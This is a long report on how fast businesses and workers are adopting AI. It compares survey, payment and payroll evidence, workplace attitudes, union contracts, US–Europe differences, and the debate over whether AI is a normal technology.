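In September 2023, 3.7 per cent of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". By late 2025 the share was about 10 per cent (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the wording was meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. A builder who used a chatbot to help write to customers could reasonably have answered no.

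In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use "in any of its business functions", and the share of businesses reporting use jumped to about 17 per cent. Allen calculates that the reported rate rose by 47 per cent in professional services and by 159 per cent in manufacturing. The larger rise in manufacturing makes sense if manufacturers were using AI mainly in the office and had not counted it before. Little of the jump can reflect new users, so the figures from before and after the change should not be read as a single trend.

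A dip of about two percentage points in the old series was a poor basis for a forecast. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart showing a fall in AI use among companies with at least 250 employees. Willison (2026) updated the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the broader question, use in these companies had risen from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to 40.7 per cent in October.

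The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026 because of an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", explains that this was formerly called AI, and gives more concrete examples, such as SI for marketing or coding. The consultancy Kent Applied lists the national results on its page *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share was 24.6 per cent in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2 and 25.0 per cent in the next two.

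Use had been growing by about 0.3 points per survey, so without the wording change the shares would probably have been about 24.9 and 25.2 per cent. With 20,000 replies, each figure has a standard error of at least 0.3 points. The new wording therefore had no clear effect, although an unfamiliar name could have lowered the share while better examples raised it.

### Payments, managers and telephone interviews

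Ramp, which provides businesses with payment cards and spending software, counts a customer as an AI adopter in any month in which it pays for an AI product. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 per cent of Ramp's sample of more than 85,000 American businesses were adopters in September 2026. Payments are a good check on surveys because they don't depend on respondents' memories or definitions of AI. But they miss free tools and AI features inside other software, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out, so the figure may be too low for Ramp's own customers. It is probably much too high for American businesses in general, since a firm that manages its spending through a young software company is likely to be readier than most to buy new software.

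The consulting firm McKinsey reports the highest figure. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 89 per cent of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries and weighted their answers by each country's share of world output. More than a third worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Of those who used AI in their own jobs, 72 per cent were executives or senior managers. A company with 50,000 employees counts as a user even if only one marketing team uses a chatbot, so the figure mostly describes large organisations.

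| Data | Who is counted | What counts as use | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey | US businesses with employees | Use in any function in the past two weeks | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |
| Ramp payments | US businesses in Ramp's data | Payment for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| McKinsey survey | Organisations of respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | May and June 2026 | 89% |

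The British government's survey is the closest in design to the Census Bureau's. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), produced for the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, draws on 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of UK businesses, conducted between 7 January and 21 April 2026. Fifty longer interviews followed, along with case studies of users that included a coach company and an outdoor play charity. The survey also covers the share of staff using AI, how often they use it and what the firm spends on it. Its results are best compared with the Census figures for the same months, when American use was between 17 and 20 per cent. Comparing them with McKinsey's would misleadingly make British firms look far behind.

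### How much of the gap is firm size?

Fewer than 1 per cent of American firms have 250 or more employees, but those firms employ 56 per cent of the workforce. Estimates of AI adoption therefore differ greatly depending on whether they count firms equally or weight them by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a special supplement to the Census survey, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the share was 32 per cent.

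Allen thinks such differences in sampling and weighting are probably the main reason surveys disagree. But in a November 2025 survey of American executives, which Allen also cites, 78 per cent of the workforce was at firms that used AI. That figure has the same kind of weighting as the 32 per cent and comes from almost the same weeks. Weighting accounts for only 14 points of the 60-point gap between 18 and 78 per cent, so who answers and what they are asked probably matter more. Executives may know of uses that the person completing the Census form does not, or may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI. About a tenth of those who complete the form say they don't know.

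Correct answers about how much AI is used can differ widely, as an invented economy shows. It has 99 firms with ten workers each and one firm with 1,010. The large firm and 22 of the small ones use AI. In those firms, 40 per cent of the staff use it, for five hours of a 40-hour week.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 23% |
| Workers employed at firms that use AI | 62% |
| Workers who use AI | 25% |
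| Working hours spent using AI | 3% |

A forecaster has to choose one of these measures before giving a number. The Census series since November 2025 is the most useful for measuring the pace of adoption because it is frequent and kept the same question for almost a year. The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent in about 46 weeks. If every firm eventually adopts AI, the logistic formula used for hybrid corn gives a slope of about 0.5 per year. At that rate, the climb from 10 to 90 per cent takes nearly nine years, about as long as it took corn farmers in Alabama. If only 50 per cent of firms ever adopt it, the climb from 10 to 90 per cent of that ceiling takes about six years. As with corn, the early data cannot show which ceiling is right.

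### Hours of use and hours saved

The GenAI Adoption Tracker follows people instead of firms, combining nine online surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64 with more than 40,000 total respondents. The table also includes figures from Allen, SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, TechInformed, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* by Bick, Blandin and Deming.

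| Survey | Workers using generative AI for work | Working time saved |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.3% | – |
| November 2024 | 31.0% | – |
| August 2025 | 37.4% | 1.7% |
| November 2025 | 40.7% | 2.0% |
| January–February 2026 | 43% | 2.2% |
| August 2026 | 40.5% | 2.1% |

The fall of 2.5 points in 2026 may be partly chance, although it looks like the start of a decline. If about 3,300 of the people in each survey had jobs, the standard error of the difference between two surveys would be about 1.2 points, and weighting the answers would increase it. Use also fell between August and November 2024 and then grew for more than a year. The share of working hours spent with AI was 5.2 per cent at the start of 2026 and 5.3 per cent in August, so any people who stopped were probably light users.

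Harvard University also compares generative AI with the personal computer, which took three times as long to reach about 44 per cent of workers, although the latest figure for generative AI is lower than that. The comparison is fair evidence that people pick up chatbots quickly. It is weaker evidence of integration into work, because an employer had to buy a computer and put it on someone's desk, while a chatbot runs on the computer already there. Someone who asks a chatbot one question also counts as a user. In November 2025, when 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for work, only 12 per cent had used it every day in the previous week.

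The figures for time saved are less reliable still. As Bick and colleagues explain, people who used AI in the past week estimate how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. On average, they think an hour with AI saves them about 24 minutes. But they may never have attempted some of that work without AI, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. The wording of the question matters here too. A Census Bureau survey found that about 55 per cent of workers used AI on the job, according to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026), but it asked about AI in general.

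Company records don't depend on workers remembering how they used AI. In the ChatGPT Enterprise data that Chatterji and colleagues studied, early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones, and marketing staff sent more than executives. Workers used it for writing, research, planning, finance and many other tasks, and no single process dominated.

The records are also limited because they don't show how long the work would have taken without AI. Output from firms that were already customers rose nearly fourfold in the nine months to March 2026, while the tracker's estimate of time saved across the workforce rose from about 1.8 to 2.2 per cent. The two figures cover different groups of people, but a forecaster who used the amount of text produced to measure time saved would probably be far too optimistic.

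### What executives report and expect

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69 per cent of the firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves, for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

More than 90 per cent of the executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 per cent said the same of sales per employee. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent on average and output by 0.8 per cent, and to cut employment by 0.7 per cent. The American executives were the most optimistic, expecting a productivity gain of 2.25 per cent. These forecasts are modest, as the average productivity gain is less than half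 a percentage point a year.

Unlike executives, American workers who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms, by 0.5 per cent. Executives know more about hiring plans, but their recent forecasts of AI's effect on jobs have been poor. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year. In the 2026 survey, only 14 per cent said it had. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so the gap is not simply due to different respondents. The share expecting cuts in the coming year has nevertheless risen to 39 per cent, a figure forecasters should discount heavily.

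Firms gave the Census Bureau similar answers. In the supplement, 2.0 per cent of firms said AI had reduced their total employment in the previous six months, 2.3 per cent said AI had increased it, and the rest reported no change. Tabarrok points out that the answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

Executives' impressions could miss small changes in pay or hours, which payroll records track better. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked such records to surveys of AI use in Denmark. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots could help most, including accountants, teachers, office clerks and software developers. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered their second survey. Monthly records gave each worker's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after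 ChatGPT launched.

They compared the change in users' earnings since the launch with the change for similar non-users. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed advantage users already had. The estimated effect on earnings and recorded hours was close to zero, and the results ruled out an average effect larger than 2 per cent. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains. Employment and hiring changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged AI use than at others.

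Young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI fell, as it had in the American payroll data on young programmers. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than elsewhere. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring juniors. It doesn't rule out that employers in general held back on hiring because they expected AI to improve.

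The method can't detect effects that reach users and non-users equally, such as lower pay across a whole occupation, and it would also miss small effects. If chatbots save users 5 per cent of their time and employers pass on a fifth of the value in wages, pay rises by 1 per cent, which is well within the study's margin of error. Humlum and Vestergaard first circulated the work as "Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects". The March 2026 version puts more emphasis on how work changed, but its payroll data still end before most of the growth in AI agents.

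Among workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41 per cent had used one at work and 7 per cent did so daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and trained staff, 93 per cent had used one and 28 per cent did so daily. About 17 per cent of users at workplaces with such initiatives had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, compared with 8 per cent at workplaces without them. Some of the new work was checking what AI had produced. Teachers reported looking for homework that pupils had written with AI, and 10 per cent of teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of AI.

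People who used chatbots were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other employed workers, but too few switched to noticeably affect average earnings. AI may have helped them get their new jobs, or ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

### Why quick uptake can have small effects

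The simplest explanation is that the savings are small. A saving of 2.1 per cent across a firm with 48 employees equals one person's time, but it is spread across many employees, a few minutes each. At the insurer's claims desk, the same saving would be less than one job out of 40. Like the bakery's owner, the insurer would find it hard to cut a fraction of a job. Even if every saved hour in the American economy had produced extra output, the total gain would be about 2 per cent over nearly four years, which ordinary swings in growth could easily hide.

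Daily users in Denmark earned no more, and small time savings do not explain why. What happens to the saved time may matter more for them. In Denmark, 85 per cent of users said they spent it on other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks. But those other tasks may have been worth less than the ones AI sped up. For example, a clerk who saves half an hour on letters and spends it tidying old files settles no more claims. Checking AI's work also uses up some of the time.

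Most firms have not changed their procedures either. In the Census supplement, 64 per cent of firms using AI had changed nothing about the business to use it, 15 per cent had trained staff and 15 per cent had built new workflows. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions. In McKinsey's survey, 80 per cent of people who used AI in their jobs said it had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent of respondents reported that it had contributed anything to their organisation's profit, about the same as a year earlier. These firms resemble the factories that bought an electric motor but kept the line shaft. Drafting a document faster does little for a customer if the document still waits three days for a signature.

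Some gains may also be real but missing from the figures so far. Employers usually set pay once a year, and a clearer letter sold at the same price does not increase recorded sales. Firms that are reorganising may look less productive for a while, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve. This explanation is plausible but needs other evidence, because the figures are equally consistent with AI having achieved nothing.

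### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would count finished work instead of relying on workers' estimates. The insurer could give its claims tool to handlers in random order and record how many claims each settles per hour and how many customers later dispute the result. If handlers with the tool settled no more claims than those without it, their reported savings were probably mistaken, or the time had gone into other work. A record of how they spent the day would show which. If they settled more claims but customers waited just as long for payment, the delay would be in a later step that the insurer had not changed.

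Testing whether procedures are the binding constraint requires comparing offices that have the same tool, only some of which redesign their work around it. A McKinsey survey offers suggestive evidence. Nearly three quarters of the respondents it calls high performers, who credit AI with at least 5 per cent of their organisation's profit, reported fundamentally redesigning workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. But there were only 92 high performers, they judged AI's contribution themselves, and McKinsey sells advice on reorganisation. Profitable firms can also better afford to redesign their work, so profit may explain the redesign rather than the reverse. An insurer with many branches could rule out that explanation by choosing at random which ones reorganise first.

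A measurement lag should shrink with time. If it explains the Danish results, people who started using chatbots in 2023 should pull ahead of similar non-users in later payroll records, and workplaces that invested early should pull ahead of those that waited. Statistics Denmark updates its payroll records continuously, so researchers could repeat the comparison for 2025 and 2026. If heavy users' pay and their employers' hiring were still no different after two more years of better tools, it would be much harder to attribute the results to a lag.

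## Attitudes, contracts and national differences

An insurer that reorganises its claims desk has to consider what its staff, its customers and lawmakers think a machine ought to do. Researchers can survey these opinions fairly easily, but a forecaster needs to know whether those opinions change behaviour.

### Which jobs people would give to machines

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations for *Performance or Principle* (2025). According to *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), each participant read official descriptions of ten occupations and said whether AI should help with the core tasks, and whether it should take them over. They answered first for current AI and then for an imagined AI that outperforms people at a much lower cost.

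A majority supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations with current AI, and 58 per cent of them with better and cheaper AI. People were much more comfortable with AI as an assistant. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (SUFE Academic Newsletter, 2026) puts support for that use at 94 per cent, even with current AI.

Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the belief that using AI for a job is wrong however well it performs. Participants rated seven statements, including that the job "should remain off-limits to machines" no matter how advanced AI became. An occupation counted as repugnant to automate if the 95 per cent confidence interval for its average score lay entirely above 4 on a scale of 1 to 7. About 12 per cent of occupations met this threshold. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists clergy at 5.91, childcare workers at 5.86 and marriage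 and family therapists at 5.64, while file clerks scored 2.17. Most people would also not hand over to AI roughly another 30 per cent of occupations, including bakers and nuclear reactor operators, but they do not clearly consider these repugnant to automate.

Doubts about performance should fade as AI improves, so a forecaster can largely include them in the capability forecast. Moral objections need a separate estimate because better AI doesn't address them. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* cites fraud examiners as an example of a job that AI is capable of doing but that people morally object to automating. An insurer might therefore face more anger over automatic fraud investigations than over automatic payments for burst pipes.

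Each occupation received only about 25 ratings, so the result for any single job is unreliable. If 45 per cent of Americans would hand over a job, there is about a 3 in 10 chance that a majority of 25 raters would say so. The overall rise from 30 to 58 per cent is much too large to be due to chance. But the answers were hypothetical, and nobody had to consider losing their own job. Riley warns that people may be less comfortable once automation starts. Principled objections can weaken over time, though, as the objection to charging interest on loans did.

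Public approval is also a poor guide to current use. People are happiest to automate clerical work such as filing, yet few receptionists use generative AI at work. Workers' own wishes are little better as a guide. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) reports that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26 per cent of use of the chatbot Claude.ai around the start of 2025. Wanting AI was clearly not enough to get it widely used in these occupations, although some of them may be small and the tools were much weaker then.

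Attitudes may matter more within a job than between jobs. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to AI and why. One academic would use it to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". A priest might let AI draw up the parish rota but not hear confession. A single score for an occupation doesn't show which tasks people are unwilling to give to AI.

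### How colleagues judge people who use AI

Someone with no objection to AI may still avoid it for fear of looking lazy. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) tested whether that fear is justified in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, which reports four experiments with more than 4,400 participants, also described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025). In the first, people who imagined using AI for a task expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier and less competent than if they had used an ordinary software tool. In the second, 1,215 people read about employees who had received help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. Participants rated the AI users as the laziest and least competent, regardless of the employee's age, sex or job.

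In the third experiment, participants acting as hiring managers chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did, and their pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who did not use it, while frequent users preferred other users. In the fourth experiment, the penalty for using AI disappeared when the job was a digital task that clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails.

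The evaluators judged strangers from a few lines of text, and Reif thinks the penalty could be weaker among people who know each other. In *Research*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) found a similar penalty for actual work. Reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9 per cent lower when they believed the engineer had used AI, although the code was identical. This penalty was larger for women and older workers, a difference Reif and colleagues had not found.

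The best evidence that such judgements change what workers do comes from *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026). Almog hired 450 American freelancers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator's ratings helped decide who would be invited back at double the pay. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI.

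Workers changed their answers to match the AI's in 30.5 per cent of cases when the evaluator could not see this, and in 26.2 per cent when the evaluator could. Visibility also lowered their accuracy from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent, even though the evaluator had been told to look for accuracy. Assuring the evaluator that the workers had a good record, and letting the workers know this, did not help. The workers were probably right to worry that following the AI would count against them. When Almog rehired some of them to rate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

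The stigma is real and does some harm, but it reduced use by only about a seventh. It may lead more people to hide their use of AI than to avoid using it. In a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG covering 47 countries, 57 per cent of employees said they had hidden their use of AI at work. Almog cites an experiment by Ling, Kale and Imas in which people under-reported their use even in a university survey, where little was at stake.

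A decline in concealment can make AI use appear to grow faster than it does. Suppose 45 per cent of a firm's staff use AI, but a fifth of those users deny it, so only 36 per cent of staff report using it in a survey. Two years later, 48 per cent use it and only a twentieth of users deny it, so 45.6 per cent report using it. Reported use has risen by nearly ten percentage points, while actual use has risen by three.

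The stigma will probably weaken. Frequent users judge other users less harshly, so each new user makes it a little easier for the next, much as imitation does in the Bass model. *Inspired or entitled?* also argues that using AI reveals less about a colleague once it is standard practice. A forecaster could reasonably expect the stigma to slow early adoption and then matter less, although nobody has yet followed one workplace long enough to show this.

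Objections to AI as a supervisor may last longer. In *Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026), 2,172 Dutch adults judged workplaces that differed only in how they monitored safety. They thought AI monitoring was as effective as human supervision but less respectful of workers' privacy and dignity, and adding a human supervisor to the AI made little difference. Yet the type of monitoring barely changed the wage they considered fair for the job. If people would not ask for more pay to accept AI monitoring, few are likely to resign over it.

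### Objections that became rules

Unions and legislatures can turn objections to AI into rules that employers must obey, as New York's drivers have helped to do with driverless taxis. Medical payment rules have a similar effect on radiology. Forecasters can predict firms' behaviour better from such rules than from surveys, provided they check what the rules cover.

The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, a Hollywood studio could not treat AI as a writer, use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or rights, or require writers to use AI. It had to tell writers if it gave them AI-generated material, and they could use AI themselves if the studio agreed. A studio could still generate a draft with AI, but the contract removed much of the saving because a person who turned the draft into a script kept the rights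 of an original author.

The two sides left open whether studios or technology companies could train AI on writers' scripts. The union reserved the right to object, and in December 2024 it urged the studios to sue technology companies that had trained AI on the scripts. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, though over their characters rather than writers' scripts. The contract's term ended on 1 May 2026, so the union and the studios had to renegotiate its AI rules after less than three years.

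Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won stronger terms. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, broke off talks in June 2024 over a gate in Mobile, Alabama, that checked in lorries without union labour, and struck for three days that October. The contract that members ratified in February 2025 forbids fully automated terminals and equipment that works without human involvement. Employers may still introduce semi-automated cranes, but they have to agree staffing with the union and add union jobs. In November 2025 the union held an anti-automation conference in Lisbon.

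The contract runs until 30 September 2030, so a forecaster can be fairly confident that no fully automated terminal will open before then at the ports it covers. Later years are harder to predict. The contract also raises wages by about 62 per cent over six years, which gives employers a stronger reason to fight the ban in the next negotiations. Even if the ban ended, they might not automate much. The separate union on the West Coast accepted automation in 2008, but only a few terminals there, at Los Angeles and Long Beach, have automated much of their container handling.

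In August 2025, Illinois enacted a law that forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes a session. They may not let it talk to clients as a therapist, make therapeutic decisions or detect emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that is not presented as therapy.

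The company behind Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, responded by blocking users in Illinois. But the law does not appear to cover general chatbots that are not sold as therapy, and people can still tell them about a divorce or a panic attack. The law limits which products companies sell and what therapists do with AI, but it has much less effect on where people take their problems.

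### The United States and Europe

Countries differ in customs, laws and attitudes, so national culture is one possible explanation for differences in their AI use. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in 2025 and 2026, and compared official surveys of firms.

| Measure | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job, early 2026 | 43% | 32% on average, from 26% in Italy to 36% in the UK |
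| Working hours spent using it, early 2026 | 5.2% | about half the US share in the UK, Sweden and the Netherlands; under a third in Germany, France and Italy |
| Working time saved, by workers' own estimates | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services, early 2025 | 7% | 4% in the EU |

The gap in hours is wider than the gap in users because Americans who use AI also use it more. The tools cost about the same in the US and Europe, so price does not explain the gap in hours.

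Bick and colleagues first estimated how much of the gap between Europe and the United States came from differences in the mix of workers and firms. Over both years, the average gap in the share of workers using AI was 10.9 percentage points. Differences in age, education, sex, occupation, industry and firm size accounted for 6.1 points, or 55 per cent. The kinds of jobs and firms mattered about twice as much as workers' personal characteristics. For Sweden, all these factors together accounted for the whole gap.

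Workers who said their employer rewarded good performance and dealt with poor performance were more likely to use AI. In Britain, only 2 per cent of firms in the bottom tenth for management practices used AI in 2023, compared with 20 per cent in the top tenth. But workers' ratings of their employer's management no longer predicted their AI use once Bick and colleagues allowed for whether the employer encouraged AI, supplied tools and trained staff. Well-managed firms seem to use more AI because they promote it. Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026) attributes most of the gap to management practices, but that is true only if these include encouraging staff to use AI.

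Employer encouragement was by far the strongest predictor of AI use. Among workers whose employers supplied neither tools nor training, 47 per cent of those encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. Given this 37-point difference, if the share of workers with an encouraging employer is 25 points lower in one country than in another, we would expect AI use to be about 9 points lower (0.25 × 37).

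Encouragement alone accounts for 80 per cent of the average gap between the United States and Europe. This cannot be added to the 55 per cent for workers and firms, because the kinds of firms that use AI most also encourage it more. Together, encouragement and the differences in workers and firms account for over 95 per cent of the gap in five of the six European countries and 67 per cent in the sixth, Britain.

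Bick and colleagues stress that these figures are correlations and don't establish what causes AI use. An employer may start to encourage AI after noticing that many workers already use it. Workers also reported the encouragement themselves, and those who use AI every day are more likely to remember it. So 80 per cent probably overestimates what European employers could achieve by copying American ones.

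### Culture or unmeasured economics?

A general European dislike of AI could explain very little of the gap, except perhaps in Britain. Culture could still affect whether managers encourage AI, but so could several things the surveys did not measure. American wages are higher, so an hour saved is worth more. German works councils, which represent employees, have a legal say over software that could monitor staff. The effects of custom and profit are hard to separate when the two vary together, as in the dispute over hybrid corn.

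Two findings in the survey count against a purely cultural explanation. First, Americans in workplaces with fewer than ten employees were not consistently more likely to use AI than Europeans in similar workplaces, although a national enthusiasm for technology should have an effect there too. Second, American use was 11 to 41 per cent higher than in the European countries for private purposes, but 18 to 68 per cent higher for work, so employers seem to widen a difference that already exists outside work. Employers can't be the cause of the difference in private use, so that is the part most plausibly due to culture, though age and education probably explain some of it as well.

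Europe was also slow to adopt earlier technologies, which suggests a cause broader than attitudes to AI. Demirer (2026), in *Discussion of "Mind the Gap"*, notes that American shops adopted barcodes and scanners four to six years before European ones, and that video streaming reached Europe five years late. Moral objections are unlikely to explain the delay with barcodes. Some of these lags had more to do with suppliers than with users, since Europeans could not subscribe to a streaming service before a company offered one.

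Researchers could test the explanations by comparing American-owned and locally owned offices in the same European city. Bick and colleagues cite earlier work that found American multinationals' European sites were better managed, and that management explained most of American firms' higher returns on information technology. If the American-owned offices also used more AI with similar local staff, workers' national culture would be an unlikely cause of the difference.

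### Reluctant users

In therapy, people's use of AI can differ greatly from their stated principles. Americans put therapists among the occupations they would least like AI to take over, yet PsyPost reported in November 2025 that one in eight American adolescents and young adults used chatbots for mental health advice. These may not be the same people, and asking a chatbot for advice is different from wanting it to replace therapists. But a forecaster who treated the repugnance score as a limit on use would not have predicted this use.

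Fear of losing their jobs does not keep people from using AI. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports that 40 per cent of white-collar workers thought AI or automation was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 per cent of manual and service workers. White-collar workers also use AI the most. In Denmark and India, people who used AI at work saw a greater threat to their own jobs than non-users did, but a smaller threat to society. Using AI may have shown them what it can do, or their employers may have given them little choice about using it.

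Worry about AI is also a poor predictor of how much workers use it in different countries. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of adults in both the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Yet in the surveys by Bick and colleagues, the United States had the highest share of workers using AI and Italy had the lowest.

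## Will more capable AI shorten the lag?

Factories took about 30 years to switch to electric motors, and New York still has no driverless taxis. These delays are a good guide to AI only if their causes would also slow a machine that can read, plan and write software. The two best-known answers appeared in April 2025. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and expected its economic effects to take decades. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people.

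The two groups later co-wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. Three of the AI 2027 writers expected AI to "radically transform the world within the next decade", while Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual growth like that from earlier technologies. Other commentators are divided too. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is a normal technology and agreed that its effects on jobs had so far been slow. Two months later, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement (Görgen, *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI While the Decision Is Still Ours*, 2026). They warned of a change that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and happen far faster (CMS, *‘We Must Act Now’*, 2026).

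Better AI can lengthen the adoption lag without delaying integration. Suppose the law doesn't allow software to settle insurance claims until 2034. If software that can do this arrives in 2027 instead of 2032, the lag grows from two years to seven, but automatic settlement still starts in 2034. A forecaster usually needs to know whether better AI will bring that start date forward.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

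Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion, which cover Narayanan's four stages from capabilities to adaptation. Narayanan gives speed limits for every stage: researchers crowd around the same ideas, products have to be reliable as well as capable, users need time to learn, and organisations, laws and customs have to change. Many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so AI as Normal Technology argues that AI could not remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, but concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

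Their evidence is strongest for decisions with serious consequences. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risks, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a medical software company, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Learning from real use also takes time. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars took two decades because engineers had to make each version safe before testing it on harder roads.

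Some obstacles have little to do with AI. Air traffic controllers still use mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation continues to hold up the slowest part.

### Agents as remote staff

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for rapid change in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. According to the abstract in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), it is "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work as well as people, will arrive by 2027. Aschenbrenner expected chatbots to develop into agents that a company could take on much like remote workers, giving them a computer and an introduction to the job.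 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument that a capable enough system could learn on the job, adapt to the organisation and solve the problems of its own deployment.

At the claims desk, such an agent would read the manuals and old files, write the software that connects policy records to the payment system, and ask a handler about anything unclear. The insurer would not have to wait a year for a software company to build a product, or spend two more years reorganizing its work around it.

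*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay from the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious organisations, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. To install a sepsis tool, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire IT experts and train its doctors. But a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask what is missing, much as a lawyer might consult a paralegal.

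The AI Futures Project cites a study from about 2024 in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. Differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap. Anthropic (2025) convincingly attributes AI's quick uptake partly to the fact that people can use it on existing equipment without special training. But doctors who use AI without going through hospital management leave the hospital's procedures unchanged. American workers overall still spend only about 5 per cent of their working hours using generative AI.

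*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects to the comparison with electricity because earlier technologies helped people act on their thoughts, while AI does some of the thinking. It adds that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about AI. That is a fair point about AI's importance, but forecasts of integration have to account for institutions. The essay concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

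Another criticism is that slow forecasts often assume AI will keep its present abilities. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) applies this criticism to the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise output by about 0.7 per cent in ten years. The estimate assumes that 20 per cent of tasks are exposed to AI and uses a finding by Svanberg and colleagues that automating 23 per cent of vision tasks would be cost-effective. Multiplying these shares gives 4.6 per cent of tasks, and a 17.6 per cent productivity gain on those tasks raises output by about 0.8 per cent. If both shares rose to 60 per cent, the same productivity gain would raise output by over 6 per cent.

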